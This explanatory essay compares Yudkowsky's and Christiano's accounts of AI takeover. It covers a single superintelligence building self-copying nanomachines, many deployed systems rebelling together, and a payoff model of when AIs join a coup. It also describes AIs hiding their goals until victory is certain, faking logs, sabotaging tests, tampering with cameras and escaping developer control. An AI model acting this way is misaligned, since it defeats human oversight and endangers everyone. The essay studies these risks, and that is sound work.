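# Yudkowsky and Christiano on how an AI takeover would happen

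## The question, and what both men already accept

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Both think that advanced AI could permanently take control of the future away from humanity, but they have disagreed publicly for years about how that would happen. In Yudkowsky's best-known example, a single AI far more capable than any person secretly builds new technology and uses it to kill everyone at once. Christiano describes a world where people have given many AI systems control over money, institutions and weapons. Those systems then fail or turn on people together, using the control they already have.

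Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how an AI takeover would happen, which matters because a danger that comes without visible failures beforehand calls for different preparations from one that builds up in public view.

### The two men

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By MIRI's account, he set it up in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he realized that such an AI would not have human values by default, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. Around 2020 its leaders grew pessimistic that their own research or anyone else's would succeed in time. MIRI now argues for stopping AI development until someone has solved alignment. Yudkowsky does not run the organization day to day. MIRI's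 *Team* page lists Malo Bourgon as chief executive and Nate Soares as president. Soares and Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Christiano has a doctorate in statistical learning theory and led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. There he contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. He later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that develops ways to analyze the internal workings of neural networks. According to his personal page, he is now ARC's executive director. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models.

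On 9 September 2026, Christiano also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the company's board too, but according to the Foundation's announcement he is a non-voting observer there.

Christiano, though more of an industry insider than Yudkowsky, is also worried about losing control of AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining neither endorses nor criticizes the company's safety practices.

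### The vocabulary

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly every task. The game of Go is a small-scale example of this gap. According to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote, Go programs went in about a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. A superintelligence would have a comparable lead in science, business and war.

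Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Suppose a police force wants less crime and trains a system to lower the number of reported crimes. A system that discourages victims from reporting crimes is misaligned, even though it can earn the same score as one that prevents crimes, as the force wanted. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) draws this contrast between reported and actual crime.

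Yudkowsky's standard for success is much lower than many readers assume. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says he would accept an AI that could carry out one huge, world-changing engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work.) He argues that practically all the difficulty is in getting from near-certain extinction to a real chance of any survivors. So when he calls alignment too hard for present methods, he means that nobody can yet stop a sufficiently powerful AI from killing everybody, not that nobody can give an AI perfect values.

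An AI takeover happens when AI systems permanently take away humanity's control over its future, whether or not they kill people. If a military's automated forces ignored orders and nobody could ever restore command, that could be a takeover even with the whole population still alive. Christiano distinguishes the loss of control from the deaths that might follow. In his 2026 statement, he says he expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that most people *could* die as a result. Yudkowsky expects those deaths.

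Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Christiano instead proposed calling takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

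People have misunderstood the word "slow". Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, several times the 3% Christiano used for ordinary growth. He would call a transition lasting a few years slow and Bostrom would call it moderate, but it would probably look extremely fast to anyone living through it. Christiano has even argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact *sooner*, because weaker systems would transform the world before superintelligence arrived. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a debate between them, Yudkowsky called that framing disingenuous. He mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody abruptly dies.

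One possible cause of a very fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that results from AI doing the research that produces better AI. If an improved system is also a better researcher, each gain can help produce the next.

A decisive strategic advantage is enough power for one actor to overcome all others combined. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that this depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The single AI in Yudkowsky's example has such an advantage over humanity. In Christiano's account, no individual system needs one, because many systems can jointly leave people unable to recover.

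### The main texts

In February 2018, Christiano set out his view of takeoff in the essay *Takeoff Speeds*. *What failure looks like* followed on 17 March 2019 and remains his best-known description of an AI catastrophe.

The two men then argued directly in writing in the autumn of 2021. MIRI deliberately left the logs almost unedited and published them in a series that also included several other researchers. On 14 September Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff Speeds* passage by passage in a chat room, then debated Christiano live. They held two more rounds that month with Ajeya Cotra, and their last conversation ran from 19 October to 27 November. They mostly discussed how smoothly AI would progress and how much change weaker systems would bring to the world before stronger ones arrived.

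On 5 June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that the first sufficiently powerful AI will kill everyone. Christiano replied on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. The first of its two parts lists nineteen points of agreement, several of which directly concern takeover.

### What Christiano accepts

Christiano's list begins with the claim that powerful AI systems have a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". He means that the systems would do this on purpose, not that a badly designed machine would break something vital by accident. He also considers this outcome much more likely than humanity destroying itself with a physical technology.

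Christiano also accepts that a dangerous AI might look well behaved. Training rewards a system for what it does, and a sufficiently capable system can work out that good performance keeps it in use and preserves its influence. A very wide range of motives, including ones no developer wanted, would then produce the same good behavior during training. Yudkowsky similarly claims in *AGI Ruin* that an AI with the wrong goals would give no sign of them until it was nearly certain of winning. If they are right, a clean record in testing is weak evidence about what a very capable system would do given the chance to take over.

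Christiano does not count on a clear warning either. He wrote that catastrophically risky AI systems could exist soon, and that there may be no strong consensus about the danger until they already pose a substantial risk of catastrophe each year. In his terms, there may be no "fire alarm", an event after which everyone agrees that the threat is real. One reason is that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so business failure will not force them to solve it. Yudkowsky calls the resulting problem the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs an AI that could kill everyone if it is misaligned. Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on that try, but he thinks people can learn more beforehand than Yudkowsky expects.

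Even a consensus might not help much. In 2019 Christiano thought humanity had an even chance of rising to a novel problem with very large stakes, and COVID lowered his confidence. He thinks "don't build powerful AI systems" is a difficult policy to carry out, because it needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to defect was smaller. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that within two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it.

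Christiano thinks most people greatly overestimate the time between AI having a large impact and AI making the world unrecognizable. He expects years rather than decades, with "a real chance that it's months". He sees no strong technical barrier near human ability, and thinks AI could go from doing a tiny share of all intellectual work to doing a large majority of it over a few years.

The takeover itself may be quick as well. Christiano thinks there is a good chance of an abrupt "coup", in which AI systems permanently disempower people who have little opportunity to resist. He complains that readers keep replacing this possibility with duller stories that suit them better. He thinks a coup could come sooner in a world full of AI-run weapons than in one that uses AI only for research and development, but by less than a year. If so, keeping AI out of the armed forces would not delay a coup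 by much.

In perhaps his largest concession to Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future if incredibly powerful unaligned AI systems were running on a server farm somewhere. He does not require them to start with bodies, legal authority or an army. He therefore rejects an objection that many newcomers would find obvious, that software in a building cannot defeat a civilization. But he doubts that AI would become that powerful before weaker AI had transformed the world.

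These are statements in a list, mostly without supporting argument, and the two men had been reading and answering each other for years. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that the shared claims are true, though it narrows what is left to argue about. The shared claims also don't settle how likely catastrophe is. In a comment on his 2019 essay, Christiano said his median outcome was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, whereas MIRI calls human extinction the default. In his 2026 statement, Christiano estimates the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

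### Why "sudden versus gradual" is the wrong summary

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a slow loss of human influence, which he called "going out with a whimper", and then a rapid and irreversible breakdown, "going out with a bang". People often mistakenly summarize the disagreement as Yudkowsky expecting a sudden catastrophe and Christiano a gentle decline. The mistake is easy to make because the piece opens by rejecting the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone, and spends its first half on the slow loss of influence.

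An article on the news site Vox missed much of this, and Christiano corrected it in the comments under the essay. One commenter objected that Christiano's wording led readers to imagine a future in which robot armies never seize control. Christiano agreed that Vox had made that mistake. He said the word "influence" had probably misled people, since he counted control of the military as a central example of it. He also agreed that a robot takeover comes shortly after the slow part of his story, perhaps about a year later. He had focused on the slow part because he thought it contained the last moments when people could still have done something.

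In Christiano's account, "gradual" describes the period before the catastrophe better than the catastrophe itself, and even that period could be short. By 2026 he was warning that a rapid intelligence explosion could lead to irreversible loss of control very soon.

Yudkowsky's standard example of a takeover has one system acting alone, while Christiano expects many systems, spread through companies, police forces and armies, to stop doing what people intended at around the same time. They also disagree about what the world will be like when this happens. Yudkowsky thinks it may look much like the present, with an ordinary economy and not very much yet changed by AI. Christiano thinks extremely powerful AI will emerge when strange things are already happening and people are probably already frightened.

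Yudkowsky usually illustrates the means of attack with microscopic machines that an AI designs and has built without anyone noticing. Christiano replied in 2022 that by the time an AI could do that, other systems would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research. The boring ways need no scientific breakthrough, because in his account AI by then helps run the institutions people depend on for protection.

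Some of this gap depends on takeoff speed, as Christiano said in the 2019 essay. His story assumes that society already uses AI fairly broadly, and faster progress leaves less time for that to happen. He wrote that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations start to resemble the stereotype he had rejected, and the same basic problems occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

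## Yudkowsky's account: one superintelligence strikes once

Yudkowsky's best-known description of an AI takeover is point 2 of *AGI Ruin*. He first makes the general claim that a sufficiently capable mind with any reasonable channel for affecting the world will not find it hard to gain overwhelming power that no longer depends on human infrastructure. He then gives nanotechnology as an example.

### The route, step by step

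The AI gets access to the internet. It emails DNA sequences to one of the many companies that will make the corresponding proteins and ship them. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a "first-stage nanofactory", a microscopic production system that builds the real machinery.

That machinery makes what Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria", which are tiny, self-copying machines built atom by atom from diamond-like carbon structures. They run on sunlight and take their carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They may join up into miniature rockets or jets to ride the jet stream around the world. They enter people's bloodstreams, hide there and attack on a timer. Yudkowsky writes that losing to such an AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second.

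The passage gives no designs, quantities or dates, and it doesn't explain how a factory made of protein would produce diamondoid. The scenario uses diamondoid for its strength. Human cells are much weaker, so a hard machine the size of a bacterium could tear through cell membranes and the white blood cells that normally kill bacteria.

### Where the idea came from

The pseudonymous physicist titotal found in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) that Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in a September 2021 tweet. The ideas behind it are much older. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular-scale factories with belts, gears and arms that would assemble materials piece by piece. He expected engineered proteins to provide the first generation of tools, the same role that mail-order proteins play in Yudkowsky's account.

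Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle took up Drexler's program in the early 2000s. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the machine their project hoped to build. It might fit on a desktop and make large diamondoid products from a simple fuel such as propane, but it would need electric power and cooling from outside. Yudkowsky's machines have no such supplies, a harder case that Freitas considered in a separate analysis of replicators loose in the environment. One existing design was already more than 91% carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen by weight, and he thought it theoretically possible, though very difficult, to build replicators almost entirely from those four elements. Such machines could multiply fairly quickly on air and sunlight.

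Yudkowsky told a version of the story at least ten years before titotal examined it. In that version, a superintelligence looks for the fastest way to increase its power and doesn't bother with money. It works out how proteins fold, orders some by email, and mixes them into an artificial ribosome (the part of a cell that builds proteins) that it controls with sound. The ribosome makes a second stage of nanotechnology, which makes a third, which makes diamondoid. The story stops there because Yudkowsky thought what came next hardly mattered from a human point of view.

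Yudkowsky once expected people to develop molecular nanotechnology without superintelligence. In 1999 he guessed that it would arrive by 2010, five years before the date Drexler had been giving. That wrong guess is a reason to discount his sense of how hard the engineering is, though it is little evidence of what a far better engineer could do.

### What the example is for

The diamondoid route supports one premise in a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

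1. AI can become far more capable than people at science, engineering and planning.
2. Such an AI could have almost any goal, and developers don't know how to give it one that leaves room for human welfare.
3. Most goals give it a reason to gather resources and to remove anyone who might interfere.
4. It will have some way of acting on the world, even if that is only email and a person willing to help.
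5. Starting from there, it can reach technology that defeats everyone and replaces the human economy it has been relying on.

If all five claims hold, the AI kills everyone once it can. Bensinger and colleagues support the claim that AI will greatly surpass people by pointing out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that an AI's "brain" can be made ten times larger by connecting ten times as many chips. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to being able to beat any human. But Go can be played entirely inside a computer, while nanotechnology can't be built there, so these comparisons are better evidence of how fast an AI could think than of how fast it could build.

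The diamondoid example concerns the last premise. Yudkowsky calls it his "lower-bound model", meaning that if a person can sketch one workable way to kill everyone, a much better planner could use that way and probably has better ones. So he isn't predicting that an AI would use nanotechnology. A few paragraphs later in *AGI Ruin*, he lists other abilities that would be enough, such as building a smarter successor on hacked computers or understanding people well enough to operate them like machinery.

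This is why refuting the diamondoid route would not refute the argument. It would still weaken it, because a lower bound only holds if the route works. Readers disagreed about how much in the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the LessWrong copy of titotal's post. One imagined Alice, who keeps insisting that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are fine, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. Alice could still be right, but her listeners should believe her somewhat less. Another reader objected that the real prediction was sabotage, and that the boilers were only one answer to people who asked how a saboteur could do it. The reply was that if ten methods, chosen as the clearest examples, all failed, anyone would worry less about the saboteur, so the failure of one should count a little.

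How much ruling out the diamondoid route should lower confidence in the general claim depends on what else supports it. Suppose somebody gives that route a 50% chance of working and all other routes together an independent 90%. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.1), or 95%, and ruling out diamondoid only lowers it to 90%. If the other routes had a 20% chance instead, the total would fall from 60% to 20%. Yudkowsky's reasoning matches the first case, but anyone who found the general claim believable mainly because of the nanotechnology should become much less confident, as in the second.

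The AI keeps its intentions secret because if it attacks early and fails, people can shut it down, and it loses everything it might have gained. If its goals stretch over a very long future, it loses almost nothing by behaving well for a few more years, so it waits. It has less reason to wait if waiting is also dangerous, for instance because the developer is about to replace it with a newer AI. One LessWrong commenter suggested that AIs competing with each other might make several attempts that were unlikely to succeed, and Christiano likewise expects weaker systems to act first.

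### The chemistry

titotal, who simulates matter at the nanoscale for a living, wanted to know how close anyone had come to diamondoid machines. The relevant field is diamondoid mechanosynthesis, in which a tool presses reactive molecules into exact positions. Ordinary chemistry leaves them to collide at random in a liquid or gas. The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to start by placing carbon on diamond, then to build complex structures, then to run many tools in parallel, and finally to make a factory that could copy itself. It hoped to complete all but the factory by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. It never placed the first few atoms.

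Almost all of the project's work was theoretical. In one representative paper, researchers simulated a tool placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool that small can't grip its cargo, so it has to bond with it and then break the bond, which titotal compares to laying bricks with your hand glued to each one. Attaching the pair to the surface was easy. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, a modest amount of energy, but pulling the carbon pair off with it took even less. A germanium-tipped tool failed in four simulations out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. Two tools that touched could also fuse, or pull hydrogen off each other and become useless. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time. titotal found this hard to believe, although a commenter thought the earlier paper had neglected vibrational energy.

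Only one experimental group joined the project, Philip Moriarty's at the University of Nottingham. It spent ten months on diamond and got a few poorly resolved microscope images. Without a clear image of the surface, nobody can tell whether an atom landed where it should, so the group moved to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and built a tiny mechanical switch on it.

IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms in 1990, and in 2003 a team moved selected silicon atoms using mechanical force alone. Chemists have made a molecular arm, powered by changes in acidity, that picks up a molecule, moves it and releases it. Researchers can fold DNA into cubes and flasks, and one group used a DNA robot to target tumors in mice. But Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used scanning probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, and that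 Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't assume that research continues at its current rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that the useful question was whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He guessed there was a 50% chance of some extremely powerful nanofactory, but only a 5% chance that it would consist of diamondoid. He put the chance that a self-copying diamondoid factory is physically possible at about 80%, while titotal put it at 10% at most. If the material could be anything, both put the chance of a self-replicating machine that outdoes natural microbes at around 95%, though titotal had no idea by how much. Both called these numbers guesses.

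The two therefore agreed that diamondoid was an unlikely choice, and disagreed mainly about experiments. titotal thought an AI working in secret would have to either employ people in a laboratory, who would work at human speed, or have people build an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo answered that people following an AI's instructions need not work at their usual pace, and that a million superintelligences with an obedient nation could build the laboratory in perhaps a year or two. He also conceded that secrecy would probably make the project significantly harder. This is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's version than for Kokotajlo's, because Yudkowsky's AI has to work in secret with one unwitting helper, while Kokotajlo's has the help of an obedient nation.

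Yudkowsky accepts part of the difficulty. He writes that it wouldn't be practical to train an AI on a million failed attempts at nanotechnology, so an AI that succeeded would have to generalize far beyond what it had practiced. He thinks a sufficiently powerful AI would generalize that far. The nanotechnology literature doesn't establish whether thinking can replace that much trial and error, which seems to be the main uncertainty about the route.

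AI has made the most progress on proteins. Yudkowsky notes that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how a protein folds, but he hears this less since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting it. Researchers have also used AI to design new proteins, some of which bound their targets in laboratory tests. This supports the step where the AI writes DNA sequences for proteins with the functions it needs. But binding a target is far simpler than joining other proteins in a beaker to form a working factory, and scientists still had to run tests to learn which designs worked. Protein design also doesn't help with any of the later steps: making diamondoid with protein tools, copying machines from air and sunlight, spreading them worldwide and setting them off together.

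Several people suggested dropping diamondoid and having the AI engineer a microbe, which avoids most of the hard chemistry. But *grey goo is unlikely*, an essay against self-replicating nanobots, points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. More importantly for Yudkowsky's argument, a microbe might kill people but could not do their jobs afterward.

### Who would run the power plants?

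AI Impacts published an objection along those lines, arguing that if everyone suddenly died in a world like today's, the AI would soon stop working too. It runs on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. Its chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, spread over many countries and dependent on skills that engineers learn from each other and never fully write down. An AI with long-term goals would be risking all of them on its untested ability to do this work. If it practiced first, people would be much more likely to notice, because it would be harder to hide a chip factory than bad motives.

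Yudkowsky already gives his answer in his opening claim, which is about capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". His AI doesn't strike until it has machinery that uses air and sunlight, copies itself and can build other things, so by then it no longer needs the power grid. A reader of the AI Impacts post added that an AI would need people for at least some time, but that the post overstated the problem because it was written without looking for solutions from the AI's side.

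The answer works, but it depends heavily on the nanofactory. Machines that only copied themselves and killed people would leave the AI without new chips. They, or the factory that made them, would also have to make computers and power supplies, and the AI would have to be confident of this before it killed the only people who could help if something broke. An AI limited to ordinary biology would lack this machinery and have to keep people alive for longer.

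Kaveh (2026) makes a related objection from physics in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, aimed mostly at *AI 2027*. He says that writers of extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and then cover the extinction itself in two or three vague paragraphs. In his view, they treat the world like a chessboard, where it is enough to know that the better player wins, and forget how long it takes to move material around the globe and how hard it is to prepare a worldwide attack unnoticed. Point 2 of *AGI Ruin* is similarly brief. Self-copying machines would avoid most of the transport problem, since they would take their material from the air wherever they went, so the argument again depends on whether an AI could build them.

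### What would count against it

The company Mechanize has called the case for doom unfalsifiable, in an essay that a LessWrong user reposted with comments as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The criticism fits one part of Yudkowsky's account, the claim that a misaligned AI would hide its goals, because an AI's good behavior can't count as evidence against that claim.

Other parts of the account are easier to test. If AI systems that clearly outclass human scientists still needed long runs of failed experiments to make anything new at the nanoscale, a secret project with one beaker would be harder to believe. Proof that no artificial replicator can do much better than a bacterium would rule out this route and many similar ones. The account would also look weaker if AIs tended to reveal bad motives while still too weak to win, because their first open move would then come long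 before the final one.

### Sable, and the year after the book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a longer story that depends less on nanotechnology. A fictional company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which conceals its goals and gets copies of itself running outside the company's control. It acquires money and gets people to work for it, many of whom don't know who they are working for. An engineered virus then spreads and causes cancer. The survivors rely on AI for treatments and on robots to replace the missing workers, until Sable no longer needs humans.

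Sable relies on human labor for most of this story instead of a self-sufficient factory, and it uses a virus instead of diamondoid bacteria. The story answers AI Impacts better than the 2022 passage does, because Sable keeps the economy going while it builds a replacement. It also drops the most striking feature of the earlier example, that everyone dies in the same second. People know for some time that something has gone terribly wrong, but they don't know what caused it.

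On 16 September 2026, a year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the events since then in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* and thought the danger had moved closer. By March, they write, Anthropic had stumbled on an ability to hack at the level of a nation-state in its Mythos model. In May, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI and quickly reached the internet. By July, OpenAI's agents were hacking other companies, and in a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. Over the summer, they write, swarms of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

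These incidents are good evidence for the early steps of Yudkowsky's route, because systems well short of superintelligence got onto the internet without permission and manipulated people. The incidents provide no evidence about nanofactories, and they fit poorly with an AI that gives no sign of danger until it is sure of victory, because people found out about these agents within months. Yudkowsky can reply that only a more capable AI would know to wait. If so, people will have detected a number of less capable AIs misbehaving before one strikes without warning.

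## Christiano's account: many AI systems turn after wide use

In Christiano's account, the AI systems already have jobs, whereas Sable has to get out of its developer's computers and find people to work for it. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to a research workshop, Christiano (2023) described the route to catastrophe he thought most likely. By the time anything goes badly wrong, AI systems run factories, warehouses and data centers, write most of the world's code, handle complicated lawsuits and make most financial trades. If there is a war, they fight it. The people who still make decisions in these fields depend on AI to tell them what is happening.

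Christiano doesn't think such a world is bad in itself. Most people already don't know how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that somebody does. Even the good futures he imagines include a point where AI systems could take over if they all tried. So the danger depends on what the systems are trying to do. The two parts of *What failure looks like* describe different ways that could go wrong.

### Part I: getting what you measure

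Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning improves systems by trial and error, so it suits persuasion much better, and Christiano expects it to widen the gap between our ability to persuade Bob and our ability to help him decide.

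The police force whose AI discourages victims from reporting crimes has this problem. At first the AI improves the crime figures partly through better policing, and everyone is pleased. Later it improves them further by hiding the force's failures and eventually by coercing citizens. People notice some of this and change the targets, perhaps by adding an anonymous survey of victims. But as the system gets more complicated, nobody understands it well enough to design the next fix, so the force gives that job to AI too, with another measurable target.

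Christiano imagines this happening across society. Companies profit by manipulating their customers and capturing their regulators. Investors who want to do good with their money are surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have done so. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a while and partly because the trouble looks like ordinary lobbying and corruption. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals, economically and militarily. Human intentions have less and less effect on what happens, even if no AI seeks power.

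For this to last, AI has to be good enough to run society without helping people much to understand it. One commenter on the essay expected that people would use AI to improve their own reasoning and that this would solve much of the problem. Carl Shulman, a researcher who argued with Christiano in the comments, thought the halfway state was unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, and that if they could no longer undo it, they would go on to lose nearly all control.

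Christiano accepted that the period described in Part I might be brief. Part I ends with people spreading through the stars while their values have little influence, and he told Shulman that this was probably its most misleading sentence. He wrote that if somebody has surrounded the sun with solar collectors by 2050, it's not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048.

### Part II: systems that seek influence

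Part II is about influence-seeking systems, Christiano's term for AI that behaves well to gain power it can later use for its own ends. Developers could create one without meaning to, because they search through an enormous number of possible systems and keep the ones that score well in training. Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that a system with the wrong goals could also score well.

Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. A great many goals would lead an AI to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is one narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to fake having it. This reassured him only a little, because unless the system had learned the goal perfectly, becoming slightly more influence-seeking could later raise its score as much as understanding the goal slightly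 better. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

In the 2023 talk he described a more specific motive: wanting a high score for its own sake. An AI that writes code can flatter the person judging it, sabotage the tests or fake the logs that would reveal an error. It can tamper with a server so that nobody can work out what happened. In the most extreme case, AI systems together take away people's power to lower their scores. Developers will catch many of the smaller tricks and train against them. A system might then learn not to cheat, or to cheat only when nobody will ever be able to correct it. Christiano couldn't say which was more likely, and put the chance of outcomes like these at tens of percent.

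Influence-seeking systems would also be hard to remove once they were in use. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way for a system to gain responsibility. Other AI systems would do most of the monitoring, because people would be too slow and would understand too little. But those systems would have been trained in similar ways and might also seek influence.

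In Christiano's account, some failures will happen in the open. An automated company might take the money and run, or a police system might start seizing resources and defend itself when people try to shut it down. People can recover from these failures while most other systems still work. But eventually people depend on AI so heavily that they couldn't recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many AI systems stop behaving as intended at about the same time. Christiano expected such a failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail and make the crisis worse, which puts other systems in conditions they never met in training. Frightened people also make mistakes. Afterward, people probably can't get rid of the influence-seeking systems.

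Shulman commented that the robot armies should be made explicit. Christiano agreed that they were an important part of Part II and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he thought the takeover would come before robots could beat a united humanity in open war, since there are easier ways for people to lose. He worried that focusing on a war would make unity and stability look like a solution, when they would only delay a takeover.

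Christiano was much less worried about robot armies in Part I. He said developers could probably train an AI to do only things that would look acceptable on video, and that such an AI wouldn't kill people, at least at first. Shulman replied that Christiano himself had written about AI tampering with the cameras. Christiano answered that most ways of tampering involve intermediate steps where a weaker AI could spot the signs, so he expected the safeguard to fail only late. He thought people should worry much more about an AI killing everyone because it acquired its own goals during training than because they gave it the wrong target, so the case for a violent takeover rests almost entirely on Part II.

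### Why separate systems would turn together

One rebellious AI isn't much of a threat in this world, because the others would oppose it or alert people, so Christiano has to explain why many would turn at once. He suggests that the most advanced systems may all have the same fault. He also compares the situation to a human revolt or coup. Each system behaves as long as it expects the others to stay loyal and crush any rebellion, but nothing deters it if it expects them to rebel too. A shock that weakens human control can change all their expectations together, without any secret plan.

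An illustration with invented numbers shows how abrupt this could be. Suppose each AI system gets 1 for staying loyal, whatever happens. It gets 5 for joining a takeover that succeeds and −10 for joining one that fails. If the chance of success is *p*, joining is worth on average

5*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 10

This is more than 1 when *p* is above 11/15, or about 73%. At a 50% chance of success, joining is worth −2.5, so every system stays loyal. If a war raises the chance to 75%, joining is worth 1.25 and they all rebel, although their goals haven't changed. Their earlier behavior would have given no warning, because they would have been equally obedient at 10% and at 70%.

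Real systems would differ, but one group's rebellion could still set off the next. Suppose some of them would lose only 5 if a takeover failed. They join when the chance of success is above 60%, so a shock that raises it to 65% turns them and leaves the rest loyal. If their rebellion lifts the chance past 73%, the rest follow. Christiano described a similar cascade, in which the world gets stranger, more systems conclude that people are losing control, and the rebels have a reason to tell others that the time has come. The easier a takeover would be, the fewer rebels it would need to start.

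Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the 2019 comments that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police each other and help prevent one. He wrote that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make such coups likely. In the illustration, Ngo's objection means that loyalty is worth more than 1 to powerful systems. If it is worth 4, a system joins only when the chance of success is above 14/15, about 93%. If it is worth 5 or more, the system never joins.

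Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that loyalty might not keep benefiting AI systems. They might expect people to take back influence from them eventually, or see a chance to seize human property in the confusion. People might even give them more power to deal with the emergency. He also doubted that a simultaneous revolt needs much coordination, since many military commanders broke away at around the same time in China's warlord era. In his view, most of today's leaders refrain from coups because they can't see what they would gain beyond the power they already have.

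The example of the warlords is a good answer to the idea that a mass revolt needs a plot, though it doesn't show how often such revolts would happen. Ngo still thought that rebels would struggle to coordinate against opposition if each AI system had about as much power as a company has now, but would find it fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He expected AI to cross that threshold eventually but was very unsure, because it depends on factors like how many powerful systems are aligned and how willing the rest are to gamble. Dai added that AI systems might also stay peaceful because they expected to end up with nearly everything anyway, which would be almost as bad.

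Asked at the 2023 workshop whether AI might take over one country first, such as North Korea, Christiano said he would be surprised. He did expect smaller failures, and thought that if the problem was real, there was a very good chance of fairly compelling laboratory demonstrations. But he also saw a risk that if developers simply train AI not to repeat each failure, it might learn that anything bad it does has to be big enough to succeed.

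### The November 2026 scenario

By late 2026 Christiano was describing a takeover that might happen before AI runs the world's factories and armies. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes the steps he set out in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A swarm of AI agents inside a leading developer gains effective control of the company. The agents copy themselves to computers outside the company, and billions of copies take over the internet's infrastructure. Then they overthrow the US government.

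The agents become powerful enough to do this through an intelligence explosion. Christiano had written in September that the first six months after AI takes over all the research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Companies also train their agents to maximize reward, the motive he had described in 2023.

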